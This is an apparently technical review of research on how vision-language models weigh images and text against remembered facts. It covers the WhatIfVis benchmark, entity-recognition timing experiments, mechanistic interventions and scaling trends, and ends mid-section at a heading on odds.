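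The WhatIfVis benchmark has 3,049 items. Each consists of a question, a counterfactual image, a sentence stating what the image shows, a context answer and a prior answer. One question is about what surrounds the Eiffel Tower. The image shows the tower in a desert, so the context answer is "desert" and the prior answer is "cityscape".

A model gets this item in four versions. Two contain the image, with an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore it. The other two replace the image with the sentence, and their instructions refer to the statement. All four end with the start of the answer ("The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by"), which the model has to continue.

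Suppose that a model sees the image and the instruction to consider it, and gives "desert" a probability of 0.4 and "cityscape" 0.2. It passes this half of the item because the context answer is ahead. With the instruction to ignore the image, it gives "desert" 0.3 and "cityscape" 0.25. Now it fails, so the item doesn't count towards its pair accuracy for images. (The probabilities are invented.)

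This scoring compares only the two listed answers, so a model can pass even if it would have written something else. Li and colleagues also used a stricter method, in which the model must write out the exact answer. Average pair accuracy for images was 14.7% with the first method and 8.2% with the second. The figures below all use the first method.

Many of the pictures come from earlier tests. Some of the counting items are from Vo and colleagues, and many of the colour and size items are from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which altered well-known attributes of objects, such as the red of a strawberry or its size relative to a fly. Li and colleagues made the weight items and some of the others with an image editor, and kept only images that two reviewers both gave the top mark.

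### Using the evidence and ignoring it

The six models come from three families (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4), with two sizes from each and at most 9 billion parameters. Their average results were:

| | Image | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Context answer when told to use the evidence | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Prior answer when told to ignore the evidence | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Both (pair accuracy) | 14.7% | 43.4% |

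Choosing between the two answers at random would give a pair accuracy of 25%, so the result for images is very poor.

Li and colleagues conclude that the gap between images and sentences arises because the models fail to use the image. The models ignored both kinds of evidence about equally often (a difference of only 0.6 percentage points). When told to use the evidence, they did so 28.2 points less often with images than with sentences. If images were harder to suppress than sentences, the difference would have appeared in the second row of the table.

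The three rows also show how often the instruction made any difference. Adding the first two percentages and subtracting 100 gives 14.6% for images and 43.4% for sentences, almost exactly the pair accuracies. This can happen only if the models almost never failed both halves of an item. On the items they failed, they must therefore have given the same answer under both instructions:

| Answers under the two instructions | Image | Sentence |
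|---|---|---|
| Changed as instructed | 15% | 43% |
| Prior answer both times | 54% | 26% |
| Context answer both times | 31% | 31% |

Replacing the image with a sentence therefore mainly reduces the share of items on which the model answers from memory regardless of the instruction.

However, equal success at ignoring the evidence doesn't mean that models suppress images as well as they suppress sentences. If an image never affected the answer, the model has nothing to suppress, so it passes the second half of the item automatically. This happened with more than half of the images. On the items where models followed the image when told to, they also ignored it when told to only about a third of the time (14.7 out of 45.7), compared with 59% for sentences.

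This comparison is also confounded, because the images that models follow are probably the ones that show the evidence most clearly. But it fits Lietzow and colleagues' finding that models shown the blue strawberry often gave the visible colour even when asked for the usual one.

### Larger models, larger gaps

The gap in pair accuracy grew with size in all three families:

| Family | Gap in the smaller model | Gap in the larger model |
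|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B) | 9.1 points | 20.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 (4B and 9B) | 18.0 points | 55.8 points |
| Gemma-4 (E2B and E4B) | 26.8 points | 41.5 points |

Larger models' pair accuracy on sentences may just have risen faster, so this doesn't mean that they are worse with images. In Qwen3.5-9B, pair accuracy on sentences must have been at least 55.8%, well above the average of 43.4%. Two sizes per family are also too few to establish a trend, although all three families changed in the same direction.

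### Sentences that state the answer

Li and colleagues describe the result for sentences as an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, because the sentence states the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the picture. The gap could therefore mean that models discount evidence because it comes as an image, or that they have trouble working out an answer that isn't stated.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* helps to separate these explanations, because its images are pictures of text. The experimenters gave 13 VLMs a passage that contradicted their memory, either as ordinary text or as an image of the same passage. They used only questions to which the model had given the same answer five times out of five without a passage. They then compared how often it followed the two versions:

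$$G=\frac{F_I-F_T}{F_I+F_T}\times 100$$

Here $F_I$ is the share of passages the model follows as images, and $F_T$ is the share it follows as text. If a model follows 60% of the images and 50% of the texts, $G$ is 10/110 × 100, or about 9.

$G$ was positive for nine of the 13 models on each of two sets of questions, which means that they followed the image more often than the text. The margins were mostly small, and the LLaVA models leaned towards text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 4.1 and 3.8, but on WhatIfVis it did 20.6 points better with sentences than with images. The two measures differ, so we can't subtract one from the other, but Qwen2.5-VL doesn't seem to discount evidence just because it comes through the vision encoder. The need to interpret the picture better explains its gap on WhatIfVis.

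The encoder can still matter if it receives too little detail. The experimenters left the weights of Qwen2.5-VL unchanged but prepared its images as LLaVA does, in views of 336 by 336 pixels. On one set of questions, $G$ fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. This may be because small print is probably harder to read in this format.

A fairer test on WhatIfVis would use sentences from which models also have to work out the answer. For the horse, the sentence could mention two front legs, two hind legs and another leg between them, without giving the total. If models then answered "four" as often as they do with the picture, the gap between sentences and pictures would have little to do with vision.

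### Redrawing the image from inside the model

Li and colleagues tested whether the unusual detail reaches the backbone by trying to reconstruct the image from the model's internal state. They took the vectors at the image positions after the backbone's last layer and passed them through a small network, the connector, to an image generator. They trained the connector and the generator to reproduce the original photograph and kept the VLM fixed.

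The training photographs were all ordinary, so the generator could not have learned to expect extra legs on the test animals. Li and colleagues then applied it to Vo and colleagues' pictures of altered animals, using one model from each of the three families. All three models had scored close to zero on these pictures. Two people counted the legs on the redrawn animals. Their count matched the altered picture in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 97.8% for each of the other two models. In smaller samples for colour, size and weight, the redrawn pictures kept the unusual attribute in 92 to 98% of cases.

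No later layer reads these final vectors, so they can't affect the answer themselves. But information about the extra leg must have passed through earlier layers to reach them, where attention heads could have read it. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the evidence but fail to use it.

The result is good evidence against one kind of perception failure, in which the encoder or projector loses the leg. It is much weaker evidence that the model registered the number five. The original pixels would pass the same test, since a good enough network can redraw a five-legged horse from them without counting its legs, using only where each leg is and what it looks like. Human viewers did the counting in this experiment, but the model has to produce the number itself to answer the question.

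A third failure is therefore possible, between the two that Li and colleagues distinguish. The fifth leg may reach the backbone in a form that a trained generator can use, but that the backbone's own attention heads and MLP layers can't turn into "five". In that case, making the model rely more on the image wouldn't help. A linear probe is a stricter test here than an image generator, because it can do far less processing of its own.

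In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the missing evidence in the models' answers instead. They had three VLMs answer each multiple-choice question about a strange picture eight times, writing out their reasoning, with some randomness in word choice. One picture shows a floating chair. In about seven of eight attempts, the model answered that the chair was on the floor, and in one of these it described the legs as resting on a rug. In the remaining attempt, it described the legs as touching nothing and answered correctly.

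Over all the questions, the share with at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points when the models had eight attempts instead of one. Ling and colleagues take this to show that the models can access the correct evidence. But this share cannot fall as the number of attempts grows. On a question with four options, like the one about the chair, a model that guessed at random would have a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

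They also found, more convincingly, that Qwen3-VL 8B made substantially fewer errors when they asked it to describe the relevant detail before answering. This would be hard to explain if the detail had never reached the backbone. But the model may not have had the detail in usable form until it wrote the description. Once the model has written that the chair's legs touch nothing, the rest of the task is much like answering from a sentence.

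### Why some studies find that images win

The averages on WhatIfVis hide large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Items | Pair accuracy, image | Pair accuracy, sentence | Models lean towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 282 | 32.8% | 49.1% | the image |
| Size | 773 | about 17% | about 28% | the image |
| Place, time and similar facts | 1,537 | 20.8% | 50.0% | memory |
| Count | 390 | 2.8% | 60.4% | memory |
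| Weight | 67 | 0.5% | 29.2% | memory |

(The last column describes the models' answers to the images. The figures for size are calculated from the overall averages, on the assumption that all five attributes have equal weight.)

These differences largely reconcile the earlier studies. Two studies that used recoloured objects, by Lietzow and colleagues and by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, found that models mostly follow the image. Vo and colleagues, who mostly used counting questions, found that models mostly give the expected answer. In WhatIfVis, the same six models show both patterns under the same instructions, so differences between models or prompts aren't needed to explain the opposite conclusions. However, WhatIfVis reuses pictures from the sources behind those studies, so this isn't independent confirmation.

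The colour of a strawberry is visible in almost any patch of it, while counting legs requires finding every leg. In the odds description, a picture is therefore strong evidence about colour and weak evidence about number. The results for sentences suggest that the main explanation is not a stronger prior about the legs of a horse than about the colour of a strawberry. When models had a sentence, they did better on count than on any other attribute, so plain evidence can overturn the remembered number.

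The results for weight are less clear. One picture shows a pencil and a basketball on a balance scale, and the model has to work out which is heavier. But models had a pair accuracy of only 29.2% even when a sentence stated the answer, so interpreting the picture can't be the only difficulty. This result is also the least certain because it is based on only 67 items.

In their appendix, Li and colleagues attribute the variation across attributes to how hard the visual evidence is to access, rather than to the later decision. This explanation fits the results for count better than the general conclusion that the models have the evidence and only lack control over it.

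The explanation doesn't fit all the results. A desert around the Eiffel Tower is about as easy to see as a blue strawberry, yet models leaned towards memory on questions about places, and did 29 points better with sentences than with pictures. Part of the reason may be wording. The sentence contains the exact word "desert", while a model that sees the picture could just as well produce "sand" or "dunes", neither of which counts towards the context answer. The choice of pictures also matters. Ortu and colleagues' models usually followed the image on absurd scenes such as the wolf howling at the sun, although these scenes are more like the Eiffel Tower in a desert than a recoloured strawberry.

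### Training and steering on WhatIfVis

Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model to follow the two instructions, using 1,136 items about place, time and similar facts. Average pair accuracy on images rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. Accuracy on colour came close to 80% even though the training set contained no colour items, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to one kind of question.

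Count and weight improved much less. If the models' only problem had been not knowing when to use the image, learning this should have helped with count about as much as with colour. This again suggests that the models had trouble getting a number from the picture, although it could also mean that counting questions were too unlike the training items. With sentences, the same procedure brought pair accuracy to 86.3%, so the gap between sentences and images grew from 28.6 to 33.6 points.

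They also looked for a direction like the one Minder and colleagues had found in Llama. They learned it in the fine-tuned models and applied it to the original ones, with no instruction in the prompt. Steering reached a pair accuracy of 37.7% on images, compared with 14.7% for written instructions, and 53.3% on sentences, compared with 43.4%.

As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the learned direction with random ones, which gave an average pair accuracy of 5.9% on images. Because this is below the 14.7% baseline, they infer that a random direction disrupts the model. But the baseline prompts contained instructions and the steered prompts did not. Without an instruction or steering, the two runs on an item are identical, so the model gives the same answer both times and its pair accuracy is zero. Measured from zero, a random direction has a small effect and the learned one has a much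 larger effect, so the control still shows that the choice of direction matters.

So a single direction can shift a VLM between image and memory, as Minder and colleagues found for text and memory. The methods and results are similar, but this doesn't yet show a shared mechanism. Li and colleagues learned the direction for images from images rather than from documents, and they don't claim that the original models were already steerable along it.

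Where in the model the choice is made could be another link. Li and colleagues patched attention outputs at the last position of the fine-tuned models. They used these models because the original ones followed both instructions on too few items. In Qwen3.5-9B, patching layers 13 to 18 was enough to switch the answer from the image to memory, and patching layers 14 to 21 switched it back. The corresponding layers in Gemma-4 E4B were 20 to 25 and 20 to 27. The widest band in any model had 12 layers.

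The paper says it compares these bands with the layers for sentences, but every patching curve it prints comes from images, so it doesn't establish that the two choices take place in the same layers. In Llama, Minder and colleagues found the choice between text and memory in layers 12 to 16 of 32, which looks similar to the band in Qwen3.5-9B, which also has 32 layers. But the backbones differ, and even among the six VLMs the position of the band depends on the model's design.

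## The same person or building named and pictured

In the WhatIfVis experiment, the contradicting evidence was a picture in one version and a sentence in the other. Paraselli and colleagues used text as the evidence in both versions and changed only whether the question names its subject or shows it in a photograph. For example, the passage might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The photograph only identifies the tower, so both versions contain the same conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

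Jia, Du and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, had already given ten VLMs false statements about pictured people and things. On average, the models kept their original answer more often than they adopted the false one. Jia and colleagues contrasted this with text models, which tend to accept the claims in a document, but they took the text results from earlier studies that used other models and other facts. Paraselli and colleagues reused some of the celebrities from this benchmark and asked the same model about each one both by name and by picture.

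### Facts that each model knows

The dataset has 37,970 pairs, each made up of a subject and a false statement. The questions are about celebrities (occupation, birth year and nationality), buildings (country, year of completion and architect) and artworks (artist and current country). Each passage gives two or three facts about the subject, one of which is false.

Before the main test, each model had to name the subject from its picture, then answer the factual question correctly without the false passage, once from the name and once from the picture. Few pairs passed this filter, from 1,088 for Ministral-3-8B to 2,600 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Some categories became tiny, with only ten pairs about architects left for Ministral-3-8B.

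The filter rules out the simplest explanation for a difference between names and pictures, that the model failed to recognise the picture. It also leaves each model with its own set of items, so comparing two models partly means comparing different buildings.

The prompt instructs the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, so an answer from memory is not an error. Only the difference between the two versions is informative.

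### Large gaps and missing gaps

The table shows the percentage of memory answers for three of the eight kinds of question, first with the name and then with the picture.

| Model | Building's country | Artist | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.2 → 83.0 | 5.6 → 37.4 | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.6 → 2.9 | 13.1 → 6.7 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.8 → 98.9 | 25.9 → 74.5 | 0 → 0 |
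| Ministral-3-14B | 91.1 → 98.3 | 37.4 → 84.7 | 7.0 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8 → 34.8 | 4.0 → 52.2 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.9 → 83.4 | 24.2 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.2 → 55.5 | 14.5 → 24.5 | 2.9 → 2.9 |

Seven models and eight kinds of question make 56 combinations. In 28 of them, the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies above zero, so the picture fairly clearly raised the share of memory answers. In three, the whole interval lies below zero. The size of the effect also varies greatly.

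Some of this variation comes from measuring the gap in percentage points. On Ministral-3-8B's 178 building items, 20 answers differed from memory when the building was named and two when it was pictured, a gap of about 10 percentage points. The odds of a memory answer were about 8 to 1 with the name and 88 to 1 with the picture, an 11-fold increase. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a slightly larger gap in percentage points on the same question, but its odds only about doubled.

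The questions about birth years may also hide a difference between naming a person and picturing them. All seven models nearly always gave the year in the passage, even though they had recalled the right year in the filter. If their memory of birth years is weak, they would follow the passage whether the person was named or pictured.

Gemma-3-27B has little gap anywhere, and it answered from memory about artists less often when given the picture than when given the name. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Ministral-3-14B still have gaps. Within the Qwen family, the gap for artists falls from 48 to 39 to 10 points as the models get larger, but the gap for a building's country goes from 13 to 3 to 20.

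### Clues in the picture

Besides identifying its subject, a picture can contain clues that the name alone does not provide. A model might guess Japan from a photograph of a pagoda it has never seen, and the style of a painting may show who painted it. In the odds description, such clues are extra evidence for the memory answer.

The pattern of gaps fits this explanation well. For artworks, the gap reached 49 points on questions about the artist but was at most 9 points on questions about the country where the work is now. A painting shows its style but not the country of its museum. Birth years are also hard to tell from a photograph.

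Paraselli and colleagues considered a version of this problem, in which a basketball jersey reveals a player's occupation. They repeated their internal experiments separately for celebrities, buildings and artworks and found similar trends. They also argue that a building's country and a painting's artist are much harder to infer without identifying the subject. This is probably true of many items, but a pagoda's appearance gives clues to its country even if the model can't identify the building.

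Two other results suggest that visible clues don't fully explain the gap. Gemma-3-27B was given the same kinds of pictures and had no comparable gap. When the experimenters also put the same photograph in the passage, answers from memory became less common, although the clues were still there. A direct test would pair unfamiliar buildings in a recognisable national style with a false statement about their country.

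### Suppressing recall in time

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to when the model detects the conflict. In the standard account of recall, early MLP layers add stored facts at the tokens of a name. They propose that when a passage contradicts one of these facts, attention at the name's tokens detects the contradiction in the early layers, and the MLP layers that follow add less of the stored fact. With a picture, the model takes longer to identify the building, so the MLP layers have already added the fact by the time the model could connect the picture with the name in the passage.

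They tested this on the smallest model from each family, using occupations, building locations and artists. In the first two experiments they measured the margin

$$M=\log P(y_p)-\log P(y_c)$$

where $y_p$ is the memory answer and $y_c$ is the context answer. If a model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Japan" 0.2, the margin is about 1.1. If an intervention swaps the two probabilities, it becomes −1.1. (These probabilities are invented.)

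#### Ablating the MLP layers

The experimenters first ablated MLP layers, five at a time, at the subject's tokens. These are the tokens of the name if the subject is named, and all the image positions if it is pictured.

Ablating the MLP layers moved the margin strongly towards the context answer when the subject was pictured, but much less when it was named. The early layers mattered most in Qwen and Gemma, and layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. The MLP layers therefore support the memory answer when the subject is pictured, but contribute little to it when the subject is named and the passage contradicts that answer.

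Ablation at every image position could also have damaged the model's ability to recognize the building. The passage is about only one subject, so a model that can't identify what the picture shows can still answer from the passage. Paraselli and colleagues checked that the ablated models rarely gave an answer other than the memory answer or the context answer, but this check can't detect a model that uses the passage only because it no longer recognizes the building.

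#### Blocking attention to the passage

The effect on names may be small because MLP layers never contribute much to recall from a name, or because they normally do but the passage suppresses them.

To decide between these, the experimenters stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the passage, from the first layer up to a chosen cutoff. When the subject was named, the margin moved far towards memory. With attention still blocked, they then restored the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from the unblocked run. Most of the shift disappeared, so blocking attention had mainly worked by changing the MLP outputs.

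With pictures, blocking attention changed the margin only a little, and restoring the MLP outputs changed it little further. The passage was evidently not suppressing recall at the image positions.

This is the strongest evidence for suppression. A lower margin could mean that the MLP layers were adding less of "France" or more of "Japan". But if they had been adding a lot of "Japan" at the name's tokens, ablating them should have moved the answer towards "France", and it mostly didn't.

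In many cases the shift towards memory peaked when the experimenters blocked attention up to the middle layers, and fell slightly when they blocked later layers too. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model also adds stored facts at the subject's name in the passage, so later attention to the passage can support memory. Jin and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL, where the word "France" in a false sentence helped the model recall "Paris".

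The route they describe also depends on prompt order. The passage comes first, so the subject's tokens can attend to it. If an application puts the image before the document, the image positions usually can't attend to the document.

#### Moving late image states to the first layer

The third experiment used back-patching, which copies an internal state from a late layer into an earlier one so that the model processes it again. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had used the method on text models that had to identify one thing before recalling a fact about it.

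Paraselli and colleagues ran each VLM on the picture without the contradicting passage and saved the states at the image positions from a layer in the second half of the network. They then inserted these states into the first layer of a run with the passage. If late recognition is the problem, this gives the model the subject's identity early enough to detect the contradiction.

The share of memory answers fell in all three models and eventually came close to the share for names. It did so with states from around the middle of the network in Gemma, and from much later in Ministral. Answers that matched neither source stayed rare, except with states from the last layers.

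The timing account predicts this result, but the result has the same weakness as the ablation. The first layers may not be able to use a state from a late layer, and a model that can no longer identify the subject would also answer from the passage. A useful check would be whether, after the same patch, the models could still name the building or recall its country without a passage.

The experimenters repeated only the first two interventions in Gemma-3-27B. Ablation had a much smaller effect on pictures than in the 12-billion-parameter model, and blocking attention moved both versions towards memory. Gemma-3-27B, which lacks the gap in its answers, therefore also appears to suppress recall for pictures. Damage from the interventions would not easily explain this match between behaviour and mechanism.

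### Too late for which step?

Paraselli and colleagues base their claim that VLMs recognise pictures slowly partly on *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which studied recall without any contradicting passage. The study asked 14 VLMs factual questions about pictured subjects that each model could identify, and compared the answers with those given from the name alone. Eleven models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 19% right with pictures, while its backbone got 30% right when given the name. Gemma-3-12B got 40% either way.

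In the text models, recall depended on early layers at the name and later layers at the end of the prompt. The LLaVA models used only the later layers when given a picture. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that LLaVA recognises the subject after the early MLP layers, too late for those layers to add the facts.

They tested this on 100 questions per model that the backbone answered correctly and the VLM did not. They copied early MLP outputs from the backbone's run on the name into the VLM's run on the picture. With the best choice of layers, this corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%.

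*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses the same difference to diagnose errors. If a model recognises a pictured subject but gets a fact about it wrong, the experimenters ask again with the subject's name in the question and the image still present. If the second answer is right, they label the fact "unrecallable" rather than unknown.

These results are hard to use as an explanation for the gap under conflict, because late recognition made LLaVA worse at recalling facts, while pictures led to more answers from memory in the experiments with false passages. Both findings can hold only if a model recognises the picture early enough for the MLP layers to add facts, but too late for attention to connect the picture with the passage. This is more plausible because the filter kept only facts that the model could recall from the picture.

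The second problem is that Venhoff and colleagues didn't find late recognition in Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models Paraselli and colleagues examined. Both models used the early layers for pictures as well as for names, and linear probes could identify the pictured object from their internal states at every layer.

The probes don't rule out a delay. They only had to distinguish 50 categories of object, which is easier than identifying a particular building. Information that a probe can read may also be in a form that the model can't match with a name. In that case, the problem may be the form of the image states rather than the time the model needs to recognise the subject. For example, image vectors could identify the Eiffel Tower well enough for MLP layers to add facts about it, but be too unlike the words "Eiffel Tower" for attention to find the matching sentence. Back-patching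 can't separate these explanations, because later image states are both more processed and more like text.

### Different components for names and pictures

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether VLMs use the same components to do a task in text as in pictures. They built a text version and an image version of each of five tasks, including counting and factual recall, and gave them to Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. For each version they searched for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance.

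The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, after a correction for chance. The overlap was 38% at the last position, 12% at the question's tokens and almost zero at the tokens that hold the name or the picture.

They then swapped parts of the circuits between the two versions. Swapping the components at the question's tokens or at the last position reduced performance only slightly, so different components there seem to do much the same job. Swapping the components that process the name or picture reduced performance to the level of random components.

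This limits how far we can call the recall system shared. Paraselli and colleagues ablated whole MLP layers, and in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B these layers appear to supply facts for both names and pictures. But within a layer, the model may use mostly different neurons for names and pictures. None of the five tasks included a contradiction, so the circuits provide no direct evidence about suppression.

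Nikankin and colleagues also tried back-patching, which raised accuracy on the image versions by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text. On factual recall it added only 0.3 to 2.4 points. As a control, they back-patched the text versions, where the extra pass can't make the states more like text. On factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma, back-patching helped the text versions more than the image versions for over half of the layer choices. Venhoff and colleagues had a similarly poor result in the LLaVA models, where back-patching corrected 13% of the answers, slightly fewer than random patching did.

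These studies used other layers and measured correct recall rather than the choice between two answers, so they don't refute the result with false passages. But they weaken the assumption that back-patching gives the model an earlier version of the recognised subject. If it did, it should help more with recalling facts about that subject.

### Image states that barely change

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the timing account more directly. They took the states at the image positions from layers 2 to 4 and inserted them into the last three layers of PaliGemma-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. The models' predictions hardly changed, whereas doing the same at the text positions ruined them. The researchers conclude that image states already carry usable meaning when they enter the backbone, and that the model retrieves it only in late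 layers.

If image states need no further processing, it is unclear what back-patching could add. But the experiment supports that premise less strongly than it seems to. The models may have extracted most of the information they needed from the image positions before the last three layers, so overwriting those positions would make little difference whatever they contained. Inserting early states at the text positions is bound to do serious damage, because these include the last position, where the model forms its answer. Inserting states from a different picture at the image positions would show whether the last layers still use them.

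The task was also much easier because the main prompt asked how many objects were in the image, which requires neither a building's name nor a fact about it. An image state can be good enough for counting objects from the second layer on without matching a name in a passage.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Both also fit the idea that a picture's form matters more than the time the model needs to process it.

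### Writing the name first

If the problem is that the picture gives the model no name to compare with the passage, having the model write the name before it answers should help. Paraselli and colleagues prompted the models to identify the subject, consider both the passage and their own knowledge in three or four sentences, and then answer. The prompt included two worked examples, one ending in a memory answer and the other in a context answer. The table gives the percentage of memory answers without and with this reasoning.

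| Model | Named | Pictured | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4 → 15.3 | 35.6 → 42.6 | 24.1 → 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.2 | 31.7 → 31.1 | 27.2 → 15.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.1 → 2.5 | 62.0 → 33.1 | 30.0 → 30.6 |

The gap narrowed only in Gemma, and that was because memory answers became more common with names. Reasoning cut memory answers sharply in Ministral, but by about the same amount in both versions.

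The timing account does not easily explain this, because once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", those tokens come after the passage and should trigger suppression like any other name. Paraselli and colleagues take the remaining gap as support for their view that the model fails to suppress recall, rather than failing to connect the subject with the passage. Their explanation requires the facts already added at the image positions to still reach the answer, which is possible because the picture stays in the prompt. Hiding the image positions once the model has written the name would test this.

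The contrast with ordinary recall supports the same conclusion. In tests by Venhoff and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on pictures from 28% to 43%, and most other VLMs improved too, though LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point. Writing the name gives the model a second chance to recall a fact, but it doesn't remove a fact the model has already recalled from the picture.

### Repeating the picture

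Paraselli and colleagues also changed the passage by replacing the subject's name with a picture and stating the false fact about "the entity pictured". The facts were about celebrities' occupations and buildings' locations.

| Subject in the passage | Subject in the question | Memory answers |
|---|---|---|
| picture | name | more than when the passage gives the name |
| picture | same picture | fewer than when the passage gives the name, and close to the rate for names alone |
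| picture | different picture of the same subject | a weaker effect than with the same picture |

The direction was the same in all three models. When the passage identifies the subject with a picture, naming the subject in the question can therefore lead to more memory answers than picturing it. The number of memory answers seems to depend on whether the passage and the question present the subject in the same form.

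A different picture may have a weaker effect because the model can't match it as early. Two copies of the same photograph give the model closely matching vectors from the start, so attention can connect them before the model has worked out what either shows. Two different photographs of the Eiffel Tower match only once the model has recognised the tower in both. A model that connects only the copies may therefore be matching images rather than recognising the subject early. In a further ablation, Qwen and Gemma showed the reverse of the earlier pattern, with MLP layers now supporting the memory answer for names. In Ministral, the MLP layers still supported it for both names and pictures.

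In practice, a system that retrieves documents will seldom find one with exactly the photograph that the user has supplied.

### One memory, two outcomes

This design shows that a model can respond differently to text and images even when it draws on the same remembered fact and reads the same contradicting sentence. Gemma-3-12B went from answering from memory 2% of the time to 83% on the same buildings, so a large difference in behaviour doesn't require two separate stores of facts or two rules for weighing evidence. It can arise earlier, depending on whether the model connects the subject of the question with the sentence about it.

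The five-legged horse is a different problem because the prompt contains no passage to match, and the picture that identifies the animal also contains the evidence against memory. Timing could still matter if the backbone recognises a horse and adds "four legs" before it has computed how many legs are in the picture. An experimenter could easily adapt the first intervention by ablating the early MLP layers at the image positions and checking whether the answer changes from "four" to "five" or only to other wrong numbers.

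## Comparisons across model sizes

If one mechanism settled conflicts with documents and with pictures, we might expect both problems to grow or shrink together as models get larger. This is hard to check because "worse with scale" can refer to three different quantities:

- how often memory wins when the prompt doesn't say which source to use
- how well the model resists context that is false
- how well the model follows either source when told to, which pair accuracy measures

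A model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Suppose that a small model and a large one each read 200 passages that contradict their memory. Half of the passages correct an outdated fact, and the other half are false. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answers to the 100 false passages | 30 | 70 |
| Memory answers to the 100 corrections | 20 | 40 |
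| Memory answers overall | 25% | 55% |
| Pair accuracy | 15% | 45% |

The large model resists false passages much better than the small one. But it also answers from memory more often overall, and it ignores 40 corrections instead of 20. Its higher pair accuracy shows that it can use either source when asked, but not which one it uses without an instruction.

In many experiments, every passage that contradicts the model's memory is false. An answer from memory is then both a failure to use the document and a rejection of a false claim, so the same result can make larger models look worse or better.

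### Early results for text

In their name-swapping test, Longpre and colleagues found higher memorisation ratios in larger T5 models and presented this as growing neglect of the passage. But all the swapped passages were false, so the largest T5 was also the hardest to mislead. The result may also have more to do with fine-tuning than with size in general, because a larger model can memorise more of the questions it is fine-tuned on.

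Si and colleagues got the opposite trend when they ran the same kind of test on GPT-3 models, which had not gone through that fine-tuning. According to Kortukov and colleagues, the larger models switched to the passage's answer more often.

Another early result comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In one of its tasks, the memo trap, a model must end a famous phrase in an unusual way. For example, the prompt might contain an instruction to write a quote that ends in "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder". Because the prompt specifies the ending, the memo trap tests how well a model follows the context when told to.

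The trend did not hold for all of the contest's tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later study by Wei and colleagues, who tested a wider range of model sizes. Many of the curves were U-shaped, with performance falling at first and then recovering in the largest models, so a decline over a few sizes is a poor guide to how larger models will perform. A single worked example or step-by-step reasoning also reduced some of the failures.

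Kortukov and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 and with 70 billion parameters, and the larger model was still more likely to keep a wrong answer if the document contained it. But a size effect on how often models keep their wrong answers would be hard to see, because even the 7-billion-parameter model kept them in at most 3.4% of cases on any set of questions.

Testing each model only on the questions it gets wrong also gives each model a different set. On trivia, this left 27% of the questions for Mistral-7B and 15% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral then kept its wrong answer in 6.2% of trivia conflicts, while Mistral-7B never went above 3.3% on any set. The larger model may rely more on its memory, but it is equally possible that the few questions it still got wrong were unusually confusing.

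### False statements and stray words

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of size more systematically, using seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). Each model had to complete a factual sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", that followed a short text. The prompt didn't say whether to use that text.

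They recorded how much the text raised the score (logit) of a word it contained:

$$\Delta_t=\operatorname{logit}(t\mid\text{text})-\operatorname{logit}(t\mid\text{no text})$$

For example, if "Munich" scores 4 without the text and 9 with it, $\Delta$ is 5. For each kind of text, they fitted a power law, $\Delta=aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A negative $b$ means the boost shrinks as models grow.

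| Text before the question | Example | $b$, Cerebras-GPT | $b$, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related true statement | "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Unrelated true statement | "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random word | "Telescope." | +0.217 | +0.156 |

An exponent of −0.330 means that a model with ten times as many parameters gets about half the boost from a false statement. An exponent of +0.217 means that it gets about 1.6 times the boost from a random word. Across the Cerebras-GPT models, the boost from false statements fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from random words rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The exponents had the same signs in both model families. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant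 words.

#### The same results in odds

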